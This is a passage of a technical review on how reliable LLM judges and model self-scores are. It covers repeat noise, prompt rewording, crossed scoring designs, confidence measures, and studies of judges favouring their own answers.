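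Having the annotators review a random sample of the pairs that passed the test would fill this gap. Fifty pairs per model, spread over the three topics, would make 200 pairs and 2,000 scores, fewer than the 2,450 scores each annotator has already reviewed. These pairs should be mixed with the flagged ones, and the annotators should not know which pairs were flagged, because someone who expects an error is more likely to find one. They should record a verdict for every score, since the share of wrong scores is far more informative than whether a pair contains any.

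If 60% of the 200 sampled pairs contained an error, the margin of uncertainty would be about seven percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish that rate clearly from the 95% or 96% among flagged pairs. The sample also has to be large enough to include more than a few missed errors. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one missed case instead of two among the 40 extra biopsies raises the estimated detection rate from 77% to 87%. Even if only 10% of the 200 pairs contained an error, the sample would include about 20 missed errors.

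The same exercise could include the 245 pairs with the largest gaps between their average scores. If the annotators found more wrong scores among these pairs than among those the Siegel–Tukey test flagged, subtracting the averages would be the better way to detect wrong scores.

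## How much scores move when nothing relevant has changed

The gap between a model's average scores for two equivalent questions is evidence about the wording or the answers only if it is larger than the gap that would appear if the model scored the same answer twice. Most studies of this repeat noise have LLM judges grade other systems' texts. A model produces scores for its own answers in the same way, so the results are a reasonable guide to how noisy self-scores can be.

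### Scoring the same text again

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models judge the same texts three times with the same prompts, at temperature 0.6. They measured the agreement between runs with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, given how often each score occurs. Alpha is 1 if the runs always agree and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. The usual threshold for good agreement is 0.8.

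$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The correction for chance matters because self-scores tend to cluster on a few values. Suppose a model scores 100 answers twice and repeats its score for 90 of them. If 8s and 9s are equally common, the two scores would differ by chance on half the answers, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. If 95% of the scores are 9s and the rest are 8s, the two scores would differ by chance on only 9.5% of the answers, so alpha is about −0.05. No answer got an 8 both times, so an 8 doesn't help identify the worse answers.

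Haldar and Hockenmaier gave each judge three tasks. The first was to label a summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source. The second was to rate summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The third was to choose the better of two conversations, or call a tie, using MT-Bench, a set of conversations between users and chatbots. The table gives the results for the first and third tasks, which use labels instead of ratings.

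| Judge | Alpha for labelling summaries | Alpha for MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version based on Qwen) | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3 (32 billion parameters) | 0.788 | 0.563 |

None of the judges reached 0.8 on either of these tasks. Even Qwen3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. The threshold is demanding for a subjective task, though, since the alpha among human judges on MT-Bench was only 0.478.

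For the ratings from 1 to 5, alpha depended on the criterion. Repeated ratings from DeepSeek-R1 and from Qwen3 agreed well on coherence and consistency, but all three judges had low alphas for fluency.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured the noise in points, which alpha doesn't show. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored answers to 29 questions from 1 to 10, with each scoring repeated 50 times at temperature 1. Scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, which gives a single score a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. Yagubyan concludes that the gap between an 8 and a 9 is not reliable evidence of a difference in quality.

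The margin is wider for the gap between two single scores, because both are noisy. The standard deviation of that gap is 0.60 × √2, or 0.85, so the margin is about 1.7 points. Noise alone could easily produce a one-point gap between equivalent questions, but it would hardly ever produce the eight-point gap, from 10 to 2, found in some of the proverb pairs.

Both models are small and no longer new. Nearly all the answers were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. Scores can't vary much so close to the top of the scale, so scores for middling answers may be noisier. The study also found that noise accounts for 44.7% of the variance in the scores, but that share is high partly because the answers were similar in quality. If some had been poor, real differences in quality would have accounted for more of the variance.

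### Noise at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the noise more for some models than for others. When Yagubyan's two judges chose the better of two answers at temperature 1, 13.3% and 13.9% of their verdicts differed from their own majority verdict. At temperature 0, the shares fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compares four Gemini and Claude judges at temperature 0. The variation in their verdicts differs roughly 40-fold, from 0.13% for a Haiku model to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers therefore can't use one model's noise estimate for another, even when both models come from the same company.

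Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature 0. It judged each pair in both orders, and Yorke combined the two verdicts into a win, loss or tie. Repeating the whole procedure changed the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100 because the changes mostly cancelled out.

That judge reasoned before giving its verdict, so a small difference early in the reasoning could change the outcome. In the four setups with reasoning, 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% in the four that asked only for a verdict. Reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because some of the shorter prompts also dropped other instructions, such as the one to check for errors. The scoring prompt in the proverb study asked for only a number at temperature 0,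 so its scores probably varied relatively little between runs, although Sonoda and Srinivasan didn't measure this.

Less noise doesn't make a score more accurate. With sampling turned off, Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges were 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate at labelling summaries than in an average sampled run. The researchers attribute this to turning sampling off, but each difference is no larger than the standard deviation between runs. Repetition had a clearer benefit, as a majority vote over three sampled runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

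Noise also depends on the task. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual questions whose answers are lists, GPT-OSS-120B scored each of 9,045 answers five times at temperature 0.7. Three models had written the answers, and 86% to 90% of each model's answers got the same score all five times.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a language model scored eight attempts at reproducing each of 39 tables, then scored them all twice more. The three scores matched for 68.6% of the attempts. The same attempt or tied attempts came top all three times for only 16 of the 39 tables. A developer who uses self-scores to choose among drafts could face the same problem, since a small change in the scores can change the winner when the drafts score closely.

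### Changing the scale

A score of 4 out of 5 should mean much the same thing as 8 out of 10. Lee and colleagues tested whether models' scores agree across scales like these. They had five older models judge texts for harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. Four of the models had about 7 billion parameters, and the fifth was GPT-3.5. The models used four scales: 1 to 5, 1 to 10, five phrases from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and yes or no.

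Scores from 1 to 5 matched scores from 1 to 10 better than they matched the phrases. Yes-or-no verdicts matched scores from 1 to 10 poorly for every criterion. The choice between a numeric score and a yes-or-no verdict may therefore affect whether an answer is judged acceptable.

Lee and colleagues also had the models score each text five times on the same scale. Mistral was the most consistent, although GPT-3.5 did better on a standard test of following instructions, so doing well on such a test doesn't guarantee consistent scoring. Averaging the five scores raised their correlation with GPT-4's scores in 19 of 20 combinations of model and criterion, by up to 0.12, but GPT-4's scores were only a stand-in for human ones.

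The scale also affects how closely language model judges agree with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that agreement was highest on a scale from 0 to 5 and lowest on one from 0 to 10, which is close to the 1-to-10 scale that Sonoda and Srinivasan used.

### Rewording the instruction

The next two studies change the wording of the instruction that tells the judge what to do. They don't change the question that the text answers. One of the pairs of instructions in *JudgeSense* is:

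- "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only."
- "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

The statement after the instruction is identical in both cases. A verdict may change because of the wording or because of noise between repeated runs, so the study measures both. Each judge sees each item four times, twice with each wording. The researchers calculate how often the verdicts agree across the two wordings and subtract how often they agree when the wording stays the same. A negative result means that rewording reduces agreement more than noise alone does.

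Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5. Its ratings matched 99.8% of the time when the instruction's wording stayed the same, and 79.2% of the time between the two wordings. Rewording the instruction therefore lowered agreement by 20.6 percentage points, or about one rating in five, and almost none of that drop was due to noise.

The full benchmark has 880 items with human labels. The 25 judges rated the coherence of summaries, decided whether statements were factually correct, and chose the better of two responses and the more relevant of two passages.

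| Task | Possible verdicts | Judges included | Average loss of agreement | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | A or B | 20 | 0.045 | No |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 | 0.034 | No |

The last column uses the researchers' threshold for a loss large enough to matter in practice, which they set after seeing the first judge's results. It also accounts for the 25 judges coming from only eight companies. Seven of the judges are Alibaba's Qwen models, and because models from one company share training data and methods, these aren't seven independent pieces of evidence. Grouping the judges by company made the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times as large. Without the grouping, all four tasks would have cleared the threshold.

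The losses for preference and relevance may still be real and large enough to matter. The evidence just doesn't establish it.

Coherence stands out partly because it has five possible ratings, so a rewording has more chances to change the result. When the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, not far above the loss for factuality. Most changes on the full scale were of one point. Coherence was also hard to judge. The best judge matched the human rating for 45% of the summaries, while answering 4 every time would have matched 35%.

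Among the judges steady enough to include, the coherence loss ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Among three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the largest wasn't consistently the least sensitive to wording.

#### Why a noisy judge can look insensitive to wording

Subtracting the noise has a drawback. A judge that often disagrees with itself has little agreement left to lose, so rewording may seem to have no effect. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the judge gives score $k$ under the first wording and $q_k$ the probability under the second. The expected loss of agreement is

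$$\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k^2 + q_k^2)}_{\text{same wording}} - \underbrace{\sum_k p_k q_k}_{\text{across wordings}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

Suppose a model is wavering between an 8 and a 9. Under the first wording the logit for 8 is higher by 0.4, and under the second the logit for 9 is higher by 0.4. The formula for temperature then gives these results:

| Temperature | Agreement, same wording | Agreement across wordings | Loss |
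|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

The model and the two wordings are the same in every row, but the measured loss falls from 1.00 to 0.04 because sampling spreads the scores under both wordings.

*JudgeSense* contains a similar case. One DeepSeek V4 Flash judge's coherence ratings agreed only 63.0% of the time with the wording unchanged and 62.8% of the time across wordings. The loss of 0.002 makes the judge look almost immune to rewording, even though its ratings were inconsistent without it. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran through an agent program that sent the items in batches and gave no control over temperature. Its coherence ratings became less consistent both with the wording unchanged and across wordings, but its measured loss from rewording shrank from 0.206 to 0.124.

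For this reason, the researchers do not interpret any result where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. They chose this limit after a pilot in which a wrong setting lowered that agreement to 86.4% and hid the whole effect of rewording. The rule excludes 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task, six of them on coherence.

The rule can bias the averages because it selects results using one of the two numbers in the subtraction. Including the excluded combinations lowers the average coherence loss from the headline figure of 0.181 to 0.158 and raises the average relevance loss from 0.034 to 0.039. The coherence loss is still the larger of the two.

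#### Whether the wordings are equivalent

The study uses forty pairs of instructions, ten for each task, and depends on the two instructions in each pair having the same meaning. A program checked that both allow the same answers and that neither reverses the meaning of "yes" and "no". In an earlier version of the benchmark, one instruction did reverse them by asking whether a text contained errors, so a judge that answered both instructions in the pair correctly seemed to contradict itself.

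Neither people nor an independent model checked whether the paired instructions call for the same judgment. The researchers assume that "factually correct" and "accurate" mean the same to every judge, and that neither wording in a pair makes a judge stricter. These assumptions look reasonable for the benchmark's short instructions, all of which the researchers printed, but part of the measured loss could come from small differences in meaning. Some pairs also differ in reading difficulty by up to 3.7 US school grades, and some place the text to be judged in different positions.

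### Five wordings of each prompt

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3 Opus write four new versions of each of their prompts for judging dialogues, summaries and answers to questions. Three human annotators then compared the versions and rated how far they asked for the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, which suggests that the versions were similar but not always interchangeable.

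Five models judged the same texts with all five versions, at a temperature near 0. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is interpreted much like alpha. Five runs with an unchanged prompt had a kappa of 0.89. With the reworded prompts, the average in the paper's results table is 0.40, but the text reports an overall figure of 0.24. Both are far below the 0.80 for human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions.

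The size of the drop depended on the task. Kappa was 0.69 when judges rated whether an answer was supported by evidence and 0.47 when they rated its correctness against a known answer. It was 0.28 when they rated the overall quality of a response from 1 to 10, which is the task most like ordinary self-scoring.

That last result overstates the effect of wording, because the versions of the prompt list different criteria. The original lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. One new version lists coherence, informativeness and how well the response meets the user's needs, and another stresses accuracy and completeness. A judge could reasonably give a creative but incomplete response different scores under these prompts. The correctness prompts are closer in meaning, so their kappa of 0.47 is better evidence that wording alone matters.

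The study also found that repeat noise can be large at ordinary settings. Five runs of the same prompt at temperature 0.7 had a kappa of 0.39, about as low as the average for reworded prompts at a temperature near 0. A researcher who compared two wordings at temperature 0.7 without repeating either could easily mistake noise for an effect of wording.

#### Combining the scores

Subasic and colleagues propose using all five wordings and combining the scores. They compared four ways of doing this on three datasets with human ratings. The table shows the correlation with those ratings.

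| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt alone | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Score that more than half the prompts agree on | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| The same, but the average if there is no such score | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The researchers favour the fourth method, which has the highest correlations, but it gives no score when fewer than three of the five prompts agree. On tasks with more than two possible scores, at least three prompts agreed for only 59% of the texts. The method leaves out many of the texts that are hard to score, which inflates its correlation. When those missing scores are filled in, as in the last row, the method does worse than the plain average on two of the three datasets. A developer who needs a score for every answer would do about as well by averaging.

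Using five prompts takes five model calls instead of one. To reduce the number of calls, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict when the first score would match the majority, so that the other prompts could be skipped. They estimate that this lowers the average to about two calls. They didn't test whether repeating one prompt five times would work as well as using five different prompts, so some or all of the improvement may come from repetition.

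### Reading a gap between two self-scores

A small gap between the scores for one pair of equivalent questions is weak evidence of anything beyond noise. Averaging repeated scores for each answer makes a gap more informative. If the standard deviation is 0.60 points, as it was for Yagubyan's judges, noise alone would produce gaps larger than those below only about 5% of the time.

| Scores averaged for each answer | Gap between the averages (points) |
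|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.4 |

These figures are illustrative, and a researcher would need to replace 0.60 with the value for their own model and prompt. Each repeat must also score the same answer. In the proverb study, the five scores per question belonged to five different answers, so their spread combines noise with differences in answer quality. Repetition also can't correct a score that is consistently wrong.

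With many pairs, a researcher can subtract the noise directly. Let $s$ and $s'$ be single scores for the answers to the two questions, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be two scores for the first answer, and let $s'_1$ and $s'_2$ be two scores for the second. If $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the averages that the model would reach over many repeats, then

$$(\mu - \mu')^2 = E(s - s')^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[E(s_1 - s_2)^2 + E(s'_1 - s'_2)^2\right]$$

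where $E$ stands for the average over many draws. This is the numerical counterpart of the subtraction in *JudgeSense*. With a standard deviation of 0.60, the squared gap between two scores for the same answer averages 0.72. If the squared gap between equivalent questions averages 1.72, then 1.00 remains, which corresponds to a typical difference of one point. Any real difference in quality between the two answers is still part of that point.

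How much a score moves also depends on its form. The coherence results show that numerical ratings change more often than choices between two options, so a change of one point means less than a change from "correct" to "incorrect". But two-option choices are not always more reliable. After correcting for chance, Subasic and colleagues found slightly lower agreement for yes-or-no verdicts (0.21) than for ratings (0.28). Most of the models Lee and colleagues tested were also less consistent when answering yes or no than when giving numbers.

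None of these studies measured the effect that the proverb study's method relies on. They changed the instruction to the judge, while Sonoda and Srinivasan kept the scoring instruction fixed and changed the question the model had to answer. The wording of that question could affect the score directly, because the question also appears in the scoring prompt, or indirectly, by leading the model to write a better or worse answer. The loss of agreement after instructions were reworded shows that harmless rewording can change a score, but we can't use it to estimate how large a gap to expect between two equivalent questions.

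## Separating scoring errors from real differences between answers

When a model answers two equivalent questions, one answer may be better than the other. In that case, the gap between their scores reflects a real difference in quality rather than a scoring error. The proverb study can't be used to separate these two causes because the question and the answer changed together.

GPT-4 Turbo gave a 9 to its explanation of why a man is judged by his deeds and a 4 to its reply about the woman, which was a question: "Does this statement reflect a universal truth or stereotype about women?" Someone who wanted to know why people say this would learn nothing from that reply, so the 4 may be right, or even too high. In that case the model's mistake was in its answer rather than its score. Sonoda and Srinivasan assume a scoring error, but that assumption fails here because the two responses aren't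 similar.

### What the spread of five scores measures

The same problem affects the five scores for a single question, because each belongs to a different answer. In the invented example that the Siegel–Tukey test flagged, question A's scores were 1, 2, 9, 10 and 10. If two of the five answers were very poor and three were excellent, those scores are accurate, and the test has detected real differences in answer quality.

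*CyclicJudge* (2026), a study of bias in LLM judges, splits the variance of scores into parts due to the task, the answer, the judge and leftover noise. The same approach works for one model that scores each of its answers to a question $K$ times. The expected variance among the answers' average scores is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{K}$$

The proverb study scored each answer only once ($K = 1$), so its data can't separate scoring noise from real differences between answers. Noise was probably the smaller part, because the scoring ran at temperature 0. Even at temperature 1, the judges Yagubyan tested had a noise variance of only about 0.36 (0.60 squared). The scores 1, 2, 9, 10 and 10 have a variance of 20.3, so almost all of their spread comes from differences between the answers.

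The first part includes both differences in quality and any mistake the model would repeat every time it scored the same answer. A wide spread can therefore come from differences in quality, scoring mistakes that vary between answers, or both. A narrow spread is also ambiguous. If the model gives five explanations a 9, all five could be good, or it could have overrated two very poor ones.

For the GPT-4 Turbo pair, the wording suggests the answers really were uneven. The answer about the man had a textual consistency of 0.994, so the other four answers to that question agreed with it almost completely. The answer about the woman had a textual consistency of only 0.517, so the other four probably made different points. A test of spread could flag such a pair even if all ten scores were right.

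### Scoring both answers under both questions

One way to separate scoring errors from real differences between answers is to have the model score each answer under both equivalent questions. For example, if the model wrote answer A for question 1 and answer B for question 2, it would score both A and B under each question.

| | Scored under question 1 | Scored under question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 8 |
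| Answer B | 5 | 4 |

The ordinary consistency check compares A's score of 9 under question 1 with B's score of 4 under question 2, a gap of 5. The other two scores show where the gap comes from. A scores 4 points more than B under either question, and each answer scores 1 point more under question 1 than under question 2. So 4 of the 5 points come from the difference between the answers, and 1 comes from the difference between the questions.

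If the two differences in a row or column disagree, the researcher averages them. With $s_{A1}$ for the score of answer A under question 1, and so on, the gap is always the sum of an answer part and a question part:

$$s_{A1} - s_{B2} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{A1} - s_{B1}) + (s_{A2} - s_{B2})\right]}_{\text{answer}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{A1} - s_{A2}) + (s_{B1} - s_{B2})\right]}_{\text{question}}$$

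The 4-point gap between A and B may still reflect a mistaken preference. If A were longer than B but no better, and the model gave long answers higher scores, the table would look the same. The 1-point difference between the two questions is easier to interpret. An answer is equally good under either of two equivalent questions, so a real difference between its scores is an effect of the rewording.

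But the researcher first has to allow for repeat noise, as in *JudgeSense*. If each cell has a single score and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.60 points, each of the two parts also has a standard deviation of 0.60, which gives a margin of about 1.2 points either way. The 4-point part is well outside that margin, and the 1-point part is inside it. Averaging repeated scores in each cell would narrow the margin.

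The crossed scores can also reveal that two questions aren't equivalent. Llama 3's answer "Like seeks like" contradicts "opposites attract" but not "birds of a feather flock together", so a sound scorer would give it a much lower score under the "opposites attract" question. If each answer scores much higher under its own question, the questions may call for different answers, or the model may be rewarding answers that reuse the question's words, as Sonoda and Srinivasan suspected. A person can usually tell which explanation fits by reading the two questions.

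Some answers to one question don't fit an equivalent question. GPT-4 Turbo's reply about a stereotype "about women" makes little sense as an answer to the question about a man. Changing "women" to "men" would fix that, but the model would then be scoring a slightly different answer.

Researchers already use crossed designs to study the wording of the scoring instruction. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes one for grading language learners' responses, in which several models score every response under every prompt, several times each. It distinguishes errors that change the ranking of the responses from errors that raise or lower all the scores. In the table above, changing the question lowers both answers' scores by a point. This doesn't affect a developer who wants the better of the two, but it matters to one who accepts only answers that score 9 or more.

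*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) also recommends keeping the responses fixed while paraphrasing the scoring instruction, because rescoring them with the same wording measures only sampling noise. In an early pilot with 20 responses, the judge gave identical scores both times, but this doesn't show how it would have scored them under another wording. The paper warns that even three wordings give only an imprecise estimate of the effect of wording. A single pair of questions has only two wordings, so a researcher would need to cross many pairs to learn how much a model's scores usually depend on the question.

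### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

For stated confidence, Xia and colleagues separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the answer by changing one at a time. They define three properties:

- *Robustness*: confidence stays the same when the wording of the prompt changes but the meaning of the answer doesn't.
- *Stability*: under one prompt, answers with the same meaning get the same confidence.
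- *Sensitivity*: under one prompt, answers with different meanings get different confidence.

The study tested ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models and four sets of factual questions. To test robustness, it used ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and left the question unchanged. For the other two properties, it sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 0.7, and GPT-4o grouped them by meaning. Two people checked 200 of these groupings and approved about 97%.

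Robustness and stability are each 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence, where confidence ranges from 0 to 1. A value of 0.99 therefore means that confidence typically varied by about one percentage point. Sensitivity is the average difference in confidence between the largest and smallest groups of equivalent answers, minus the average difference within the largest group, ignoring the sign of the result.

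The table shows half of the methods on SciQ, a set of science questions, averaged over the models.

| Method | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Classifier on the model's state after the question | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
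| Classifier on the model's state after the answer | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |

Stated confidence hardly varied with the wording of the instruction or the answer, but it also hardly varied when the answer's meaning changed. On PopQA, the hardest dataset for the models, stated confidence had robustness and stability scores of 0.98, but its expected calibration error was 0.61.

#### Why ignoring the answer looks like stability

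Xia and colleagues simulated a scorer that bases its scores only on how hard the question is. If it estimates that 70% of the answers to a question are correct, it reports 0.7 for all of them. Its stability is a perfect 1.00 because equivalent answers get equal confidence, but its sensitivity is 0 because correct and wrong answers also get the same score.

The fourth row of the table is a real example of this. That classifier makes its estimate before the model has written anything, so the estimate can't depend on the answer. Stated confidence, which the model gives after seeing the answer, behaved almost the same way.

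Two different answers can both be wrong and then deserve equally low confidence. To account for this, Xia and colleagues separated out the pairs in which only one answer was correct. Across the four sets, the average sensitivity of the probability of "True" rose from 0.23 to 0.35 for these pairs, while that of stated confidence barely changed, from 0.084 to 0.089.

#### What the three numbers leave out

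High sensitivity isn't enough either, because it doesn't account for which answer got the higher score. When asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model sometimes answered "Convex" and sometimes "Concave". It gave 100% confidence to "Convex", the wrong answer, and 0% to "Concave", the right one. Its sensitivity was still a perfect 1.00, because the measure doesn't use an answer key and so can't show which answer should have scored higher.

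The robustness of 0.99 comes from rewording the request for an answer. When the researchers instead reworded the request for confidence, robustness across the four sets fell to 0.91. Some of those versions used phrases such as "highly likely" instead of numbers, so part of the drop may come from converting the phrases back into numbers.

The questions all had short factual answers, and most of the models are no longer current, so a new model's quality scores for long explanations may not be equally unresponsive.

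### Adding a reference score

Crossing can show that a score follows the answer, but checking whether the score is accurate requires an independent judgment of the answer's quality. This problem is common in studies of self-bias, because a model that scores its own answers above other models' answers may simply write better ones.

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) use human scores to separate the two explanations. In simplified form, their equation for judge $j$ is

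$$\text{judge's score} = a_j + b_j \times \text{human score} + c_j \times \text{own} + \text{error}$$

The variable "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 if another model did. The constant $a_j$ measures how lenient the judge is with all answers, and $b_j$ measures how closely its scores follow human scores. The self-bias, $c_j$, is the extra score the judge gives its own answer when the human scores are equal. In the paper's example, $b_j$ is 0.8 and $c_j$ is 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

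The full equation has another term for *family bias*, a judge's tendency to favour answers from related models, as when one Claude model scores another's answers. It also adjusts for differences between the criteria.

The researchers collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models in the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families. Three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on six criteria, including completeness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. The same nine models then served as judges.

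| Judge | Estimated self-bias |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Positive |
| Claude v2, Claude 3 Sonnet | Almost none |
| Llama 3 8B | Negative |

The Claude and GPT judges also favoured answers from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The biases were small, but so were the differences between models. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and a gap of 0.02, about the size of the self-bias, could decide whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked higher.

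#### Disagreement among the raters

The estimates are only as good as the human scores, and the raters' average Krippendorff's alpha was just 0.28. Alpha was low even though all three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, because most answers got high marks and the raters would often have agreed by chance. The raters were much less consistent when answers differed in quality.

Alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.47 for completeness and helpfulness but only about 0.15 for conciseness, logical robustness and faithfulness. The low agreement on faithfulness makes it harder to interpret the result for Llama 3 8B, whose negative self-bias was largest on that criterion. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest that the model was too critical of its own faithfulness, but its answers may also have contained errors that the raters missed.

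Noise in the human scores can make an unbiased judge look biased toward its own answers. Suppose a judge scores every answer at its true quality, and its own answers are 0.5 points better than the others. Suppose also that, among answers from the same source, only 60% of the variance in the human scores reflects quality. The regression then gives the human scores a weight of 0.6 instead of 1, so it explains only 0.3 points of the judge's advantage and wrongly attributes the other 0.2 to self-bias. For the same reason, a model with worse answers than its competitors would look biased against its own answers.

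This could account for some of the pattern in the table, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the strongest judges and Llama 3 8B was one of the weakest models. It explains GPT-3.5 Turbo's positive result less well, because that model was older and weaker than GPT-4o. The estimates stayed similar when the researchers replaced the human scores with averages from LLM judges and when they controlled for length. But LLM judges may share preferences that people don't have, so replacing the human scores with theirs is weaker support than using more reliable human scores would be.

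### How much self-bias remains after controlling for quality

Other studies replaced the human raters or compared equally poor answers. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had a model choose between its own answer and another model's, then compared its choices with the majority choice of three independent models. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time, while the independent models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers relative to this reference. The Llama model preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so comparing only the two models' choices would have suggested self-bias. The reference is imperfect too, since the independent models' choices matched those of human annotators 74% of the time on a sample of 100 instructions.

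By this measure, smaller models were far more biased. The Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points too often, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer a different explanation for why models vote for their own worse answers. A model that can't tell a good answer from a bad one will pick its own bad answer about half the time, even if it doesn't favour itself. They therefore measured how likely a judge was to vote for its own answer when that answer was the worse of the two. They then replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the same competitor, measured again, and counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-bias.

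For the Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests that the earlier study also used, the results were:

| Parameters (billions) | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Difference from other models' worse answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest model's apparent self-bias was close to random choice. The larger models voted for bad answers less often, but when they did, whether the answer was their own mattered more. In this family, self-bias grew with size, the opposite of what the earlier measure suggested. Across all their experiments, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant after the correction.

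#### Results on models from 2026

The results of two studies of current models seem to conflict on whether models favour their own answers when they aren't told who wrote them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven did on average. The difference averaged 1.22 places and ranged from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

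The scores were less uniform. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other models did, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own 0.75 points lower. Yet Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other models did. A harsh scorer can give its own answer a low score and still rank it first, because it scores the competing answers even lower. Comparing raw scores from different models therefore mixes self-bias with how harshly each model scores. The constant $a_j$ in the regression removes this difference in harshness.

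These rankings show that the models disagree, but not which of them is right. A model presumably writes the kind of answer that scores well on its own criteria, and on some questions those criteria may be better than the other models'. The doctors' review of the answers could settle this, but it was incomplete. Doubling an answer's length was also associated with a score 0.59 points higher, which could reflect useful detail or a bias towards long answers.

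Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models choose story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model made 30 selections of 20 elements, and the models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and the other models' selections 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

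After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, the average self-bias was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. The two studies suggest that the preference in the medical rankings came from something in the written answers, such as style or choice of evidence. But the tasks also differed in other ways, so this isn't a direct test.

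Chae and colleagues then ran a two-by-two experiment. They paired selections that a judge had rated about equally, one made by the judge and one by another model. The judge rated each selection three times with the label "your own selection" and three times with a label crediting another language model.

| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
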